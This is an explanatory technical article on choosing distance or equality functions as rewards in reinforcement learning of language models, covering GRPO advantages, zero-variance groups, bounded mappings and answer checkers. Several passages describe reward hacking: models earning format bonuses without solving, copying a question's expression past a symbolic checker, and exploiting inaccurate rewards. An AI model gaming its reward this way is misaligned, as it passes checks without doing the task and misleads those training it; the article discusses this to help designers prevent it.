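# Choosing a Distance or Equality Function as the Reward When Correctness Is Hard to Specify

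## What a reward distance function is and when correctness is hard to specify

A reward distance function is a fixed rule that compares a language model's output with a stored reference answer and returns a number. In reinforcement learning, that number is the reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. For an arithmetic problem, the rule can simply return 1 if the two numbers are equal and 0 otherwise. Equality is too strict for a software fix, a translation or a box drawn around an object in a photograph, because an output can differ from the reference and still be good. The designer then has to choose a measure of closeness, and training will favour whatever scores well on that measure, including outputs the designer never had in mind.

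### How a reward changes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, choosing each according to a probability. In reinforcement learning, the training program samples several complete outputs from the model for each prompt, gives each output a score, called its reward, and adjusts the model to make the tokens of the better outputs more probable and those of the worse ones less. Practitioners call each sampled output a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt a group. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) describes a typical set-up, which samples eight rollouts per prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. GRPO is the usual method for turning these comparisons into updates.

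In supervised fine-tuning, the older alternative, a model learns to copy the reference answer token by token. Here, training uses the reference only to compute one reward per rollout and never shows it to the model, so any merit that the reward rule doesn't measure has no effect. Training also compares each rollout's reward with the average for its prompt. If all eight rollouts receive the same reward, the prompt contributes nothing.

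The Chinese company DeepSeek popularised this approach in January 2025 with its model DeepSeek-R1. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) first trained a version called R1-Zero without worked solutions to imitate. Each training step sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions. The reward was an equally weighted sum of two rule-based parts: an accuracy reward for a correct final answer and a format reward for putting the reasoning inside designated tags. On the 2024 papers of AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The team avoided neural reward models, which are networks trained to judge quality, for these reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which the model in training finds outputs that score well without being good.

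The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), lists what the rules had to check. For each of the 26,000 mathematics questions, the model received a reward of 1 if its answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. The science questions were multiple choice, and the coding problems came with test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.

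Much of the method's success depended on that selection. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that only 60.3% of real mathematics exam problems, and 45.4% of exam questions drawn from many subjects, had a single numerical answer that rules could verify. The method now underpins most open reasoning models, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, and researchers are extending it to medicine, science and open-ended writing.

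### The steps inside a reward function

Even "1 if equal, otherwise 0" takes several steps, and each one can go wrong by itself.

The program first has to extract the answer. If a rollout ends "so the total is 42 dollars", taking the last number in the text works, but it fails if the model adds a remark with another number in it. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, recommends making the model put its final answer in a fixed slot, such as a box, and refusing to guess when the slot is missing. He learned this from an evaluation in which the model's reasoning used up the 512-token limit before it reached the box. A fallback pattern then extracted an intermediate number from the reasoning, which made the model look broken. With a longer limit, thinking mode switched off and only boxed answers accepted, the same model scored 90.5%.

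Next, the program normalises both answers by removing differences that do not matter, such as spaces, currency signs, or "12.0" instead of "12". A program that compares strings will reject "0.5" if the reference has "1/2". Rejecting a correct output like this is a false negative, and accepting a wrong one is a false positive.

The reward function then compares the output with the reference. It can use an equality check, which returns either same or not the same, or a similarity score, which measures how close the output is to the reference on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a match.

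The program maps that result to a reward. A binary reward has two values, usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. A graded reward can also take values in between, so it can give partial credit to an output that is not fully correct.

Last, the designer has to settle what a malformed output gets, one from which the program can extract nothing. The whole function then has this form, where y is the output and y\* the reference:

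R(y, y\*) = −p, if y is malformed

R(y, y\*) = g(s(y, y\*)), otherwise

Here p is a penalty, s is the comparison and g is the mapping. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) used this form for code patches, giving a reward of −1 for a malformed patch and a text similarity between 0 and 1 for any other patch.

The same comparison s can produce different rewards depending on g. Suppose s measures the overlap between two rectangles. The reward is graded if g returns the overlap unchanged, and binary if g returns 1 for any overlap above one half and 0 for any below. A designer who is unhappy with a reward may therefore need to change g rather than the metric.

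The penalty for malformed output affects what the model learns first. Suppose that four of eight rollouts are malformed and receive −1, while the other four score 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The average is −0.3, so all four well-formed rollouts score above average, even the poor ones. At this stage the model mostly learns the format. Once malformed outputs become rare, it learns mostly from differences in quality, which is probably the order the designer wants. Adding a separate bonus for format is riskier. Verma describes runs in which the format reward climbed to its maximum while accuracy stayed at zero, since the model could earn the bonus without solving anything. R1-Zero had such a bonus and still improved, perhaps because it started from a model that could already solve some of the problems.

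### Turning a distance into a bounded score

Many natural measures of error are distances that equal 0 for a match and have no upper limit. A temperature forecast can be off by 3 degrees or by 3,000. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other, and it can grow with their length. The simplest reward would be the negative distance, −d, but it has a serious flaw.

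Suppose the right answer is 100, and four rollouts miss it by 1, 2, 3 and 1,000. With −d as the reward, the average is −251.5. The three close rollouts score 250.5, 249.5 and 248.5 above the average, and the fourth scores 748.5 below it. The update rightly pushes the model away from the fourth answer, but it treats a miss of 1 and a miss of 3 as almost the same. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, doesn't fix this, because the three close rollouts end up at 0.580, 0.577 and 0.575. Without that division, this prompt affects the update more than any prompt in the batch whose errors are of ordinary size.

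A bounded mapping removes most of the problem. Two common ones are max(0, 1 − d/T), which falls in a straight line and stops at zero, and exp(−d/T), which decays and never quite gets there. T is a scale that the designer picks. With T = 10 they give:

| Distance d | max(0, 1 − d/10) | exp(−d/10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.14 |
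| 100 | 0 | 0.00005 |

With the linear reward, the four rollouts receive 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0. After the same normalization by the standard deviation, these become about 0.85, 0.57, 0.28 and −1.70, so the good answers are ranked again.

The linear reward gives 0 to every answer that misses by more than T, so a miss of 20 and a miss of 100 earn the same, and a model whose every attempt falls outside T gets no signal about how to improve. The exponential reward still ranks closer answers higher at any distance, though the differences become tiny for large misses. T therefore has to match the errors the model makes at the start of training. A value that suits a good model may give a weak one only zeros.

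The exponential can also apply to just one aspect of an output, such as its length. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) uses SARI, a standard metric for simplified text, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Outputs with extra content often scored higher under SARI than the same outputs cut short, so an exponentially decaying factor multiplies the reward once an output is more than five words longer than the reference.

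A bounded reward can still have a large influence on the update, because dividing by the standard deviation can magnify a small difference when the rest of the group is nearly uniform. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) gives the maximum size of a normalised value in a pool of n values as (n − 1)/√n, which is about 2.5 for eight values and about 14 for 200. In its experiments, which pooled up to 200 values, a bounded extra reward term produced normalised values between 5 and 9 in size. *StructReward* (2026) clips normalised values to the range from −3 to 3. It samples eight rollouts per problem, which already keeps the values below 3 in size, so the clip should never take effect, although it would in larger pools.

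### Four reasons why correctness is hard to specify

"Hard to specify" covers several different situations, and a similarity score means something different in each.

**Many outputs are acceptable, but there is only one reference.** Suppose a program crashes on an empty list. One programmer adds a check at the top of the function, another catches the error further down, and both repairs work. If the reference is the first repair, a textual comparison gives the second a low score. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) notes that open-ended requests in general can be met in many valid ways. Closeness to the reference is only a proxy for correctness, and it can also give a wrong answer a high score, since a patch that differs from the reference by one character, "<" for "<=", may be wrong. It helps to add more references or to compare meaning or behaviour, where such a comparison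 exists.

**Testing can be too slow or too expensive.** Most software is correct if it does what its users need, and a good set of tests would show whether it does. The obstacle is running the tests. Guo and colleagues explain that DeepSeek did not apply large-scale reinforcement learning to software engineering because each evaluation took too long. Writing the tests also costs money. *UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on models that operate graphical interfaces, calls hand-written tasks expensive because the instruction, the starting configuration and the reward all have to agree. Proofs are now a partial exception, since a proof checker such as Lean can verify a formal proof mechanically. But as Gupta and Joshi point out, it certifies only the formal statement, which may not be the problem someone meant to pose.

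**Correctness comes in degrees.** Suppose a model draws a box around a dog. The reference box is 100 pixels square, and the model's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 9,000 pixels and together cover 11,000, so their IoU (intersection over union, the shared area divided by the total area) is 0.82. An equality check would return 0, the same as for a box around the wrong dog. The graded score is hardly a proxy here. Verma rates overlap as "essentially" the goal itself, with a low risk of gaming, but considers word overlap in question answering open to gaming.

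**The reference is itself uncertain or wrong.** Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry. The weather record is accurate, but a single outcome can't show whether 70% was a good forecast. Other references are wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates of 11% for the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of short programming tasks, and about 20% for the labels in PRM800K, a collection of grades for individual steps in mathematical solutions. No distance function can fix a wrong reference, and a smoother one still rewards the model for getting closer to the wrong answer. Among the remedies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, only rechecking the labels worked against wrong references.

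A task can have more than one of these problems. Code patches have the first two, and so, more or less, does the Catalan simplification work. It used a reference metric "out of necessity rather than preference" because Catalan had no metric that works without references.

### The order in which the decisions arise

The choice of reward depends first on whether the program can test answers for equality, either by comparing them directly or by running them and comparing what they do. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, argues that such conditions largely determine the choice. Where code runs and tests are easy to run, it recommends using the test results as the main reward, with similarity at most as an aid. Where the target is a fragment that cannot run, or a written description of a program, similarity to a reference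 becomes the main reward.

If equality is impossible to check or too strict, the type of output narrows the options. Numbers can be compared by difference, boxes by overlap, sets by shared members, and texts by edit distance or one of many competing metrics. It makes sense to consider partial credit only after this step. Partial credit gives the model something to learn from on problems it cannot yet solve, but it also creates ways to score without solving them. The designer then decides how close an answer must be to count as correct, at what distance the reward reaches zero, and whether some parts of the reward should count only when others are satisfied.

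The designer should then test the function before training starts. *UI-Mate* first checks that the reward is 0 for the untouched starting state and 1 for the reference solution, which takes little effort and also works for other tasks. A function that fails this check has a bug, but passing doesn't guarantee that the function matches the instruction, so UI-Mate then stress-tests each evaluator against the task's requirements.

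## How reward values turn into model updates

Training computes advantages from the distance function's rewards and uses those advantages, rather than the raw rewards, to update the model. Computing the advantages removes some differences between metrics and greatly amplifies others.

### From reward to advantage

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples a group of G rollouts for each prompt and gives rollout i a reward rᵢ. Its advantage is

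Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the G rewards in the group. Every token of the rollout gets this same advantage. Write sᵢ for the direction in which the parameters must change to make rollout i more probable. The group's contribution to the update is then the average of Aᵢ · sᵢ. The full method also limits how far one update can go, and often adds a KL penalty, which is a charge for drifting away from the starting model.

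Under GRPO, adding 5 to every reward raises the mean by 5 and leaves the advantages unchanged. Multiplying every reward by 100 also leaves them unchanged, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor. A similarity score therefore trains the model the same way on a scale from 0 to 100 as on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantages still depend on which rollouts tie, how the metric ranks the others, and how it spaces them relative to the spread of the group.

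### Binary rewards and groups without variance

Suppose that the reward is binary and that a share p of the rollouts in a group is correct. The mean is then p. Each correct rollout lies 1 − p above it and each wrong one lies p below it, so the variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Dividing by its square root gives

A(correct) = (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

A(wrong) = −p / √(p(1 − p)) = −√(p/(1 − p))

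For a group of eight, the values are:

| Correct rollouts | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success gets a large push and a rare failure a large penalty. (Some programs divide by G − 1 instead of G when they compute the variance. The largest advantage in a group of eight is then 2.47, hence the limit of about 2.5 given earlier.)

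Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, use these two values to rewrite GRPO as a contrast between the correct and the wrong rollouts of a group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the update equals the standard deviation of the rewards times the difference between the average s of the correct rollouts and the average s of the wrong ones. The multiplier would be the variance, p(1 − p), if GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation. Dividing the variance by the standard deviation leaves the standard deviation. For the same difference between the averages, an evenly split group moves the model about 1.5 times as far as a group with a single success.

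If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, the formula becomes 0/0. Programs usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, so every advantage comes out as 0. Now let p be the model's chance of success on the prompt, and treat the rollouts as independent. All G succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so

P(zero-variance group) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

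With G = 8 rollouts, the chance that all of them fail is below 1% for a prompt the model solves half the time, 43% for one it solves 10% of the time, and 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. Doubling the group to 16 lowers the last two figures to 19% and 44% but doubles the sampling compute. No group size helps on a prompt the model never solves.

Real collections of problems contain many such prompts. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems for which another team had recorded how often Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 64 attempts. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would on average yield a zero-variance group. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%. The share was still 17% with groups of 64, since the model had solved 11% of the problems in either all or none of its attempts.

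The share also changes during training. Hard problems leave it once the model sometimes solves them, and easy ones enter it once the model stops failing them. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 artificial prompts, the share rose towards 100% as the simulated model mastered them.

The main argument for a graded reward on hard tasks is that a group with no correct answer still produces an update, because two wrong answers rarely have exactly the same similarity score. But the update is only useful if the higher-scoring wrong answers are better.

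### One group under several rewards

Suppose a model writes eight patches for a bug, none identical to the reference patch. Their similarity scores are 0.62, 0.60, 0.58, 0.55, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.20, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of about 0.148. The table shows their advantages under three rewards: exact match, the raw score, and a binary reward that gives 1 for any score above 0.5. The last two columns use a second set of scores with the same mean but a tenth of the spread.

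| Score | Exact match | Raw score | Threshold at 0.5 | Compressed score | Advantage from compressed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0 | +1.15 | +1 | 0.467 | +1.15 |
| 0.60 | 0 | +1.01 | +1 | 0.465 | +1.01 |
| 0.58 | 0 | +0.88 | +1 | 0.463 | +0.88 |
| 0.55 | 0 | +0.67 | +1 | 0.460 | +0.67 |
| 0.40 | 0 | −0.34 | −1 | 0.445 | −0.34 |
| 0.35 | 0 | −0.67 | −1 | 0.440 | −0.67 |
| 0.30 | 0 | −1.01 | −1 | 0.435 | −1.01 |
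| 0.20 | 0 | −1.69 | −1 | 0.425 | −1.69 |

With exact match, the model learns nothing from this group. The raw score uses every difference, including the one between 0.62 and 0.60, which might come only from a variable name. The threshold ignores differences between scores on the same side of 0.5, so it penalizes 0.40 as much as 0.20. The choice between the raw score and the threshold depends on whether the finer differences reflect quality.

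The compressed scores are more troubling because they produce the same advantages as the original scores, even though the best and worst patches now differ by only 0.042, a gap that few people would trust in any measure of text similarity. GRPO makes the squared advantages in each group add up to the same total (8 for a group of eight) unless all the rewards tie. A group of nearly equal outputs therefore counts as much as one that contains both good and terrible ones. The tiny constant in the denominator does little to prevent this. With a constant of 0.0001, a common choice, the spread of the scores would have to be about a thousand times smaller than the original before the advantages fell by even 40%.

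A threshold at 0.5 would turn the compressed group into a zero-variance group, which seems right for eight patches of nearly equal quality. But with a threshold at 0.45, four patches would get +1 and four would get −1. Rounding the scores to one decimal place has the same weakness, because the top four become 0.5 and the bottom four become 0.4, which GRPO also scales to +1 and −1.

An outlier has the opposite effect and shrinks the differences between the other rewards, as the miss of 1,000 did in the earlier example. If the worst patch is malformed and receives −1 instead of 0.20, the gap in advantage between the patches scoring 0.62 and 0.30 falls from 2.16 to 0.63. A heavy penalty for malformed output therefore weakens the comparison among the well-formed outputs in the same group.

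### Dropping the division, or dividing by something else

Several methods keep the subtraction of the mean and change the rest.

RLOO (the letters stand for REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each reward with the average of the other rewards in the group:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (average of the other G − 1 rewards)

Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") subtracts the average of the whole group and stops there:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean

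The two differ only by a constant. The RLOO advantage is G/(G − 1) times the Dr. GRPO advantage, or 8/7 for a group of eight, and a change in the learning rate can make up for that. Another option is to subtract the group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of all rewards in the batch, which contains many prompts. If that standard deviation is 0.2, the methods treat the two sets of scores as follows:

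| Method | Original scores, best and worst | Compressed scores, best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.15 and −1.69 | +1.15 and −1.69 |
| RLOO | +0.19 and −0.29 | +0.019 and −0.029 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.17 and −0.25 | +0.017 and −0.025 |
| Division by the batch's standard deviation | +0.85 and −1.25 | +0.085 and −0.125 |

In the last three rows, a prompt whose rollouts barely differ has a tenth of the influence of one whose rollouts differ clearly. The overall size of the numbers matters less because most training runs use the optimiser Adam, which adapts its step size. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Adam compensates for a rescaling common to all prompts, but it doesn't compensate for a change in the balance between the reward and the KL penalty.

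Once the division is gone, that balance makes the scale of the metric matter again. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, give the standard formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β. It multiplies the starting probability of each output by a factor proportional to exp(reward/β), so only the ratio of reward to β matters. For the best and worst patches above, with β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the best patch over the worst by exp(4.2), about 67, under the original scores, but only by exp(0.42), about 1.5, under the compressed scores. Switching to a metric with a narrower range without changing β therefore in effect strengthens the penalty.

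For binary rewards, the division also changes which prompts the model learns from most. Bay and Yearick show that, in the limit of large groups, GRPO maximises the average over prompts of 2 arcsin √p, where p is a prompt's success rate, while Dr. GRPO maximises the average of p. The slope of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a 50% success rate and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%. GRPO therefore gives a small gain on a very hard or very easy prompt more than twice the weight of the same gain on a prompt at 50%. In the simulation, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 0.99 within 150 steps, while Dr. GRPO raised it to 0.88. Each simulated prompt had its own single parameter, so, unlike in a language model, learning on one prompt could not help or harm another.

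DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) discards zero-variance groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full of groups with mixed results. It still divides by the standard deviation for the groups it keeps. In the same simulation, DAPO learned fastest but drew 3.5 times as many samples. Its filter removes few groups when the reward is graded, because similarity scores rarely tie exactly, and it would keep the compressed group above.

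### When the differences are noise

The division can do harm when the small differences in reward are mostly error. Suppose each reward is the sum of the rollout's true quality and an error with a standard deviation of 0.02. On one prompt, true quality has a standard deviation of 0.2, so error accounts for 1% of the variance in the rewards. On another, the rollouts are about equally good, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and error accounts for 80%. GRPO scales both groups to the same standard deviation, so the second prompt influences the model about as much as the first, even though most of its influence comes from error.

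Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this reasoning to explain the results of an experiment in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user requests, with eight rollouts per request and a learned reward model that scored each response. Removing the division raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, a test in which another model judges the responses, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on the creative-writing part of a second test, Arena-Hard. Variants that also rewarded diversity gained 3.5 and 5.3 points on AlpacaEval, though one of them lost about a point on Arena-Hard. The division made little difference for mathematics problems with a binary reward. With that reward, the same answer always gets the same score, and two scores differ only when one answer is right and the other is wrong.

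Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, turn the argument into a bound. With K rollouts per prompt, the mean squared error of GRPO's estimate of the ideal update is at least

(1/K) · (σ²/V) · E‖s‖²

where V is the variance of the rewards for the prompt, σ² is the part of it that comes from noise, and E‖s‖² is the average squared length of the directions s. At a fixed noise level, halving V doubles this floor. The growth has a limit, because V includes the noise and the ratio σ²/V cannot exceed 1. For the two prompts above, the ratios are 0.01 and 0.80, so the floor is 80 times higher for the second.

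"Noise" here means that the same output would get a different reward if the program scored it again, as happens in games with random events. A fixed distance function always gives the same output the same score, so σ is 0 and the bound is uninformative. But the function can still score one of two equally good patches higher because it happens to use the same variable names as the reference. That error is as useless for training as noise, and GRPO amplifies it in the same way. It may even be worse, because a preference for the reference's wording is consistent and so doesn't cancel over many rollouts, as random errors tend to.

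RAGEN-2 goes further than DAPO. It proposes ranking the prompts in each batch by the variance of their rewards and training only on the top ones. Wang and colleagues trained four copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, each on a different quarter of the ranked prompts in every batch. The copy trained on the highest-variance quarter solved 21.1% of the puzzles, and the next solved 19.5%. The two trained on the lower half solved 10.7% and 11.0%. The method works only when variance reflects the quality of the rollouts rather than chance. In FrozenLake, a navigation game, filtering no longer helped once the randomness of the environment reached 80%.

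FrozenLake is also a reason not to drop the division everywhere. The game gives a reward only for reaching the goal, so rewards can be rare. In the unfiltered runs, GRPO reached a peak success rate of 70.9% and Dr. GRPO only 23.2%. On the other three tasks in that comparison, the two were within one percentage point of each other. Dr. GRPO as published also removes a length normalisation, so the missing division may not explain the whole gap on FrozenLake.

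### Fractional rewards in a recommender

In the recommender study by Li, Jiang and colleagues, the prompts are Reddit requests for films, books or music that several people had answered with different titles. The model writes a ranked list of 20 titles, and each position gets its own reward and its own advantage, calculated over eight lists. The study compared binary and fractional rewards for titles that only some of the people had named, using otherwise similar training runs.

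The established method, Rank-GRPO, draws one person per training example and gives a reward of 1 for each title that this person named. At the start of training on the film data, all eight lists earned the same score in 55% of the comparisons, so the model could learn nothing from them. Counting titles from everyone who replied lowered that share to 12%. This can be done with the union, which gives 1 for a title that anyone named, or the mean, which gives the fraction of people who named it.

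Li, Jiang and colleagues prove that binary and fractional rewards behave differently when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight with binary rewards and at least one hit and one miss, the standard deviation (computed with G − 1) lies between 0.354 and 0.535. The division therefore changes the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of at most 1.51. Fractional rewards have no such limit. Suppose 40 people answered, and one of the eight lists contains a title that only one person named. The rewards are seven zeros and one 1/40. After the division, that list gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as if all 40 people had named the title and the reward had been 40 times as large.

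When the team trained Llama-3.2-3B with the mean as the reward and GRPO's usual division, the run diverged. The KL divergence, which measures how far a model has moved from its starting point, rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. This seemed to confirm the danger, but the run also lacked a safeguard that the team used elsewhere, a small extra reward together with a token limit that kept the lists near 20 items. With that safeguard, another model, Qwen3.5-2B, trained normally on the mean. It recovered 22.5% of the titles that people had suggested, the same as with the union, against 21.0% for Rank-GRPO. Over three random seeds, the difference between the union and the mean was 0.08 points, far too small to be meaningful. Li, Jiang and colleagues say that their result on fractional rewards describes "a worst case, not a typical outcome".

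In the same study, dividing by the batch's standard deviation did slightly worse than dividing by the group's, by 0.6 points for the mean and 0.7 for the union. Li, Zhang and colleagues found the reverse when they removed the division. The rewards probably explain much of the difference. A title is either on somebody's list or not, and even a hit on a rarely named title gives real information about the list, whereas a learned reward model can rate two equally good responses 0.01 apart for no reason. Text similarity to a single reference seems closer to the learned reward model, so the division is more suspect there, but neither experiment tested such a metric.

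### Reward variance and the speed of learning

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a metric can rank every output correctly and still be a poor choice. The theorem concerns the reward variance, which is the variance of the reward over the outputs that the current model is likely to produce. This equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two outputs drawn at random from the model, so it depends on how far apart the rewards are, whereas accuracy, as the paper defines it, depends only on their order.

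Let V be the reward variance under the starting model, averaged over the training prompts. The theorem states that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least

c · V^(−1/3)

where c depends on the size of the desired gain, the KL penalty, the maximum output length and the network. The bound applies to the gain in the reward used for training and equally to the gain in true quality. If V falls to an eighth, the minimum time doubles. Compressing all scores tenfold, as in the example above, reduces V a hundredfold and makes the minimum time about 4.6 times as long.

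The proof starts from the known fact that the gradient, which sets the size and direction of each step, shrinks towards zero as the reward variance does. To rule out a slow start followed by rapid acceleration, Razin and colleagues also show that the higher derivatives shrink, so the gradient cannot grow quickly.

The theorem holds for any model that chooses each token by the usual softmax formula, which includes ordinary language models. Its other assumptions are more restrictive. It assumes that gradients are exact, as if the program averaged over every possible output instead of sampling eight, and that training proceeds in infinitely small steps. Two further results rely on a stronger assumption, that the model stores a separate adjustable number for each possible output. The first is that training with a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost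 completely inaccurate one. The second is that which of two rewards works better can depend on the starting model.

The theorem also doesn't cover GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With exact gradients, this division would completely undo a uniform compression of the rewards. With sampled rollouts, low variance still causes problems. The division magnifies noise when the reward is graded, and a binary reward produces groups with zero variance, which provide no learning signal even after the division.

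Razin and colleagues also tested the idea on real models. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, and used a strong reward model as the true reward. They compared this true reward with five less accurate rewards and a version of the true reward that kept the ranking but compressed the scores, all on a common scale. The compressed version, with perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.111, improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate rewards with variances of up to 0.630. For the first couple of epochs, one of the less accurate rewards worked better than the true reward. Its benefit later levelled off, and with such rewards true quality can eventually fall as the model learns to exploit their errors. Across the six rewards other than the true one, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality after one epoch. An average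 of variance and accuracy had a higher correlation, 0.94, although six rewards are too few to estimate either correlation precisely.

The designer therefore has to consider the model as well as the task when choosing a metric. If the eight similarity scores above are typical of a starting model, the similarity reward has a variance of 0.022. An exact-match reward has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate, and this exceeds 0.022 once the model succeeds more than about 2.2% of the time. At a success rate of 5%, exact match has about twice the variance of the similarity score, and the theorem gives it the lower minimum time. But the theorem assumes exact gradients. In a real run with groups of eight, 66% of the groups would have no variance under exact match, while almost every group would have some under the similarity score. Larger groups or DAPO's resampling narrow that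 gap, but both require generating more samples.

Exact match may be the better reward for a stronger model. If the model solves 60% of the tasks, exact match has a variance of 0.24 and fewer than 2% of groups tie. Its similarity scores may all be close to 0.9, with the remaining differences mostly due to wording. A similarity metric that helps a weak model can therefore harm a strong one, or the same model later in training.

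High variance alone doesn't make a metric a good reward either. When Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models on several starting models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score each time, but it was too inaccurate for true quality to rise with that score. Before training, a designer can sample a few groups of outputs from the starting model, score them with each candidate metric, count the ties and calculate the variance. The designer can then read some of the high- and low-scoring outputs to see whether the variance reflects differences in quality.

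## Checking for equality: exact, normalised and executed comparison

The designer first has to find out whether a program can test the answers for equality. Two answers can count as equal if they match character by character, match after normalisation, or represent the same mathematical object, and two programs can count as equal if they produce the same result when run. Looser tests accept more correct answers, but they need more complicated code and sometimes accept wrong answers too.

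### From matching text to matching values

Suppose the reference is "1/2". A plain string comparison accepts only those three characters. The normaliser in this example deletes spaces and final full stops and turns LaTeX, the code in which mathematicians type formulas, into plain text. A numerical check computes both values and tolerates a small difference, while a symbolic check treats both answers as exact expressions. If the last two also start by tidying the text, they accept the following:

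| Output | String | Normalised string | Numerical, tolerance 0.01% | Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1/2 with a final full stop | no | yes | yes | yes |
| \frac{1}{2} | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 2/4 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 0.5 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 50% | no | no | depends | depends |
| 0.49999 | no | no | yes | no |

The result for 50% depends on whether the parser reads the percent sign as a division by 100.

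Math-Verify, Hugging Face's open-source checker, is a common choice for the symbolic comparison. It searches the output for the final answer and parses both it and the reference answer into expressions for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. If the two expressions are not identical, the checker can subtract one from the other and try to simplify the difference to zero, which is how it can match √8 with 2√2. Simplification can take very long, so the checker stops it after a few seconds, which can make it reject a correct answer.

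The parser can also cause errors. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that parsing the reference can alter the expression, and that Math-Verify can still go wrong on unusual formatting or on problems with several answers. Two older checkers produced more errors of both kinds in the same tests.

A looser check can accept wrong answers. If the task is to factorise x² − 1, a symbolic check accepts "x² − 1" because it equals the reference (x − 1)(x + 1), so a model could earn full reward by copying the expression from the question. For such tasks, the reward function has to check the form of the answer as well as its value.

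### How often rule-based checkers are wrong

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four checkers on rewritten versions of 4,990 reference answers. The rewrites could not change an answer's meaning, so every rejection was a false negative. The checkers were Math-Verify in two configurations, the string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project, and a cascade that tries string, numerical and symbolic comparison in turn.

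| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Unreduced fractions, such as 2/4 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math normaliser | 95.2% | rejects all |
| Cascade | 87.3% | crashes on all |
| Math-Verify, default (LaTeX) | 79.9% | accepts all |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | rejects all |

The normaliser's first place is misleading, because the middle column counts only the kinds of rewrite that each checker is meant to handle. The normaliser is not meant to handle unreduced fractions, so its failures on them do not lower its score. The cascade's missing 12.7% were all crashes, and it classified every other rewrite correctly.

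Spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in Math-Verify's default configuration. For example, it accepted \frac{1}{2} but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. A designer can prevent such errors with a line or two of code that runs before the checker.

Xin also looked for false positives by adding 1 to the reference answer or subtracting 1 from it. Three of the checkers rejected all these wrong answers. The cascade rejected them for references below 10,000 but accepted every one from 10,000 upwards, because its numerical step allows a relative error of 0.01%, and 10,001 is within 0.01% of 10,000. Being off by one is a typical mistake in counting problems, and this tolerance can reward it. Comparing whole numbers exactly would fix this.

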